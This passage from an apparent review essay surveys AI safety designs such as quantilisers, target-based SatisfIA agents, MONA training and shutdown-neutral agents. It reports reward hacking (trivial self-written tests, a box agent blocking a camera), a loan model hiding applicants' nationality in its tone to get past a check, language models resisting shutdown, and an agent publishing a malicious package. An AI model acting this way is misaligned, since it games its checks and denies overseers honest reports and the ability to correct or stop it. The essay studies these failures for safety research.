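The theorem counts possible settings, but a designer chooses one on purpose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the argument on the grounds that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. By the same counting, if most dishes contain meat, a vegetarian would eat it under most rearrangements of her tastes. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict what a particular system will do. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom starts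 from a given goal and asks what would help achieve it. Companies also mostly give their agents long tasks, and an agent can't finish a long task if someone switches it off halfway.

### What more optimisation does to a small mistake

The shared means would matter less if the goal were exactly right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training gets an agent's values almost right and the agent then becomes more and more powerful.

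In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because they then crash. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1. It would pass a test that allows disagreement about one outcome in four.

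One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues consider gives each outcome x a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(k·g(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x without optimisation, g(x) is the agent's value for it, and k is the agent's optimising power. The effect of raising k depends heavily on how likely the crash was to begin with. The table compares a case where all four outcomes start out equally likely with a case where the crash has a chance of one in a million and the other three are equally likely.

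| Optimising power k | Crash starts at 1 in 4: chance of a crash | Average value to people | Crash starts at 1 in a million: chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 | 99.9% | 0.00 |

When the crash is rare to begin with, moderate optimisation benefits people, and only heavy optimisation is disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use the same sort of reward to improve on the present.

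Cross and colleagues also consider a case where both the world and the values vary continuously. However strict the test, some value function will then pass it and still lead to the worst outcome, because it can match human values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst point. Caring about the same things as people isn't enough either. A restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, may value meals so highly that it gives up satisfaction completely.

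These results show that some value functions that pass the test are dangerous, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their spike isn't a very natural function. The results are still a reason to limit optimisation as well as improve the goal, and Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers as one way to limit it.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

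Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things a person might do in its place. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to things people might do.

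Ryan Carey, in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), states the property that makes this useful. If people would choose action a with probability D(a), the quantiliser chooses it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is harmful, and q is 0.01. Out of a million plans, the quantiliser keeps the best 10,000. At worst, the harmful plan is among them, and the quantiliser picks it one time in 10,000. If the harmful plan scores too low to be kept, the chance is zero. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest score. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which plan is harmful or why.

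The same reasoning applies to hidden costs. If ordinary plans have an average hidden cost of £2, the hidden cost of a quantiliser with q at 0.1 averages at most £20. So the quantiliser is certain to do better than imitation only if its visible results are worth at least £18 more. Other methods can't guarantee a limit on hidden cost in this way. A maximiser with a penalty for unusual plans still settles on a single plan, as *when to use quantilization* points out, and that plan might carry all the hidden cost.

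A quantiliser's protection can disappear when a harmful plan has several steps. If stealing a login takes three steps, and people in the same position would take each one 1% of the time, the whole theft has a one-in-a-million chance. But a quantiliser that chooses each step separately with q at 0.01 may take each step with a probability as high as 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1, so it could commit the theft every time. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Choosing whole plans at once would limit the chance of theft to one in 10,000. However, with 100 options at each step there are already a million three-step plans, and SatisfIA's researchers expect searching through every plan to become impractical in complex settings.

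The guarantee also depends on how hidden harms and benefits are distributed. It holds if the score may overstate how good a plan is but can't greatly understate it. Suppose half of people's plans do enormous unnoticed good and the other half do equal unnoticed harm. The average hidden harm is zero, but a quantiliser might select only the harmful half. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

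Ordinary actions do not always stay harmless either. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* compared the method to paying teachers according to test scores but capping the bonus, so that good teachers don't need to teach to the test. The reply was that choosing at random among high-scoring teachers works only if the amount of false performance is limited, and all the teachers might be exploiting the test as much as they can.

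Carey tested quantilisers on three computer tasks in which the score differs from what the designer wants. In one, a simulated hopping robot gets points for leaning forward, and a maximiser leans until it falls over. In the others, a car gets points for being far to the right when it should be reaching the finish line, and a pinball player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than the maximisers. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offers a guarantee. One difficulty may be a shortage of examples, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four.

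Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also applies to quantilisers if every possible outcome is equally likely in the starting distribution. Most of the protection therefore comes from starting with a distribution of ordinary actions, not from choosing at random. MIRI gives the example of an agent that could reach its goal by handing the work to a maximiser. A quantiliser would rarely do this if it is very unusual in the starting distribution. That assumption was safer in 2015 than it is now, because people now routinely hand work to AI agents.

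### Aiming for a set amount

SatisfIA's researchers want to avoid maximising utility altogether. In their simplest design, the agent has to make the *expected* total of some quantity equal to a target. Requiring only that the expected total be at least the target would still allow the agent to maximise it.

In their example, an agent at home wants apples, and the market sells packs of three. The agent can buy one pack or two. If it walks, it will certainly get there, so it can expect any average from 3 to 6 apples. If it takes public transport, it arrives in time only two times in three, so it can expect an average from 2 to 4. Suppose the target is 5. Only walking makes that possible, and at the market the agent buys one pack with a probability of 1/3 and two packs with a probability of 2/3:

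1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 6 = 5

If the target is 3 and the agent takes public transport, it has to aim for an average of 4.5 when it reaches the market, because it comes home with nothing on one trip in three. SatisfIA's algorithm adjusts the target this way at every step. Its designers prove that the agent will hit the target on average if its world model is correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest averages it can achieve.

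Bostrom's paperclip maker would have no reason to keep checking under this rule, because raising its expected total above 32 would be as much a failure as letting it fall below. But hitting an average isn't always safe. An agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature could get the right expected temperature by tossing a weighted coin to decide between causing an ice age and causing runaway heating. SatisfIA's algorithm therefore chooses less extreme actions when it can. Many plans usually have the same average, so the designers can add rules for choosing among them, such as preferring plans that change little in their surroundings or have less varied results.

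The limit applies only to the quantity in the target. An agent could still steal exactly the right number of apples, unless one of the further rules prohibited the theft. The method also requires the designer to write the decision rule by hand, and SatisfIA's researchers explicitly rule out letting one large network learn it. Today's language model agents are built on such networks, so the method can't simply replace the way they choose actions.

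### Rewarding only plans that an overseer understands

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a way to train networks by reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent an agent from learning a strategy of several steps that earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. Ordinary training rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA trains the agent to choose the action a with the highest value of

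r_now(a) + r_approval(a)

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. The idea is close to Christiano's approval-directed agents. In particular, whatever the agent writes down for its own later use gets credit for looking useful and not for how things turn out.

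Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments. In two of them, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps:

- **Programming.** The model first writes ten tests for a piece of code, then writes code to pass them. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, which made them trivial to pass.
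- **Loan decisions.** The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but encoded it in the tone. It noted that a Welsh teacher asking for $5,000 wanted a relatively small loan. When only the nationality changed to English, it warned that the same income left very little to spare.

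In the third environment, a simple agent pushes boxes on a grid. It is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera then detects the box and ends the game. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both boxes.

MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three tasks. The programming model got a lower reward in training but wrote code that did better on thorough tests it hadn't seen. The loan model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the applications didn't affect its accuracy. The overseer's estimates didn't have to be very good. In the programming task, by design, they didn't account for how well the tests covered the problem.

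The approvals did have to be independent of results. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each rewritten application, and the researchers used the outcome as the approval. The model soon learned again to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewriting. Experiments with short-sighted learners by Krueger and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, a company might lose some of MONA's benefit if it trained several agents with the method and kept the one with the best final results.

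MONA can't prevent a bad action that pays off in a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. An agent also has an incentive to make its action look better to the overseer than it is. And even if a strategy is no longer rewarded, the agent may still follow it for some other reason, such as a tendency it had before this training.

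The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The experiments don't measure this drawback on any realistic task. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and people could usually catch and correct bad behaviour. That advice seems less sound after the break-ins of 2026.

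### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Bostrom's argument for why agents would preserve themselves assumes that an agent prefers to achieve more by running for longer. Elliott Thornley, whose criticism of coherence theorems relies on gaps in an agent's preferences, proposes designing agents with such a gap. They would have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent would prefer three coins to two in a ten-minute run, but would have no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one, however many coins it collected in each.

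In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to behave this way in simple grid games. An agent collects coins until the game ends, and can make the game longer by stepping on a button. Suppose it can get at most three coins in the short game and six in the long one. An agent trained only to collect coins would always press the button. Cullen and colleagues use two measures instead. *Usefulness* compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could get in a game of that length, so three coins in the short game count as much as six in the long one. *Neutrality* is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. They reduce the reward for repeating the same length, which encourages the agent to vary it. In earlier tests, Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents trained with a similar reward learned to be both useful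 and neutral.

A perfectly neutral agent still presses the button in half its games, which would be bad if the button disabled its off switch, so Thornley's proposal needs a further step. If the agent loses something by disabling the switch, such as one coin in a game of any length, then leaving the switch alone is better at every length, and an agent with no preference about length has no reason to disable it. This is a good argument when the agent loses something by resisting shutdown, but it gives no protection when the agent loses nothing. The agent also has no reason to repair an off switch that breaks by accident.

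If Wentworth and Lorell are right that a system gains by filling in such gaps, a capable agent might fill them and come to prefer longer runs after all. Thornley's policy for avoiding losses shows that an agent can keep the gaps without loss, but it doesn't show that training will preserve them.

The results on grids also may not apply to the agents that companies sell. According to a 2026 study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), unfinished tasks cause some leading language models to resist shutdown. Those models learned from text and many kinds of reward, so a grid game with a few fixed lengths can't show whether a preference for finishing the job would survive Thornley's training. Even an agent that was indifferent to shutdown could do harm while it was running. Nobody tried to stop Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package, so such indifference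 would have helped only if someone had been watching and switched it off in time.
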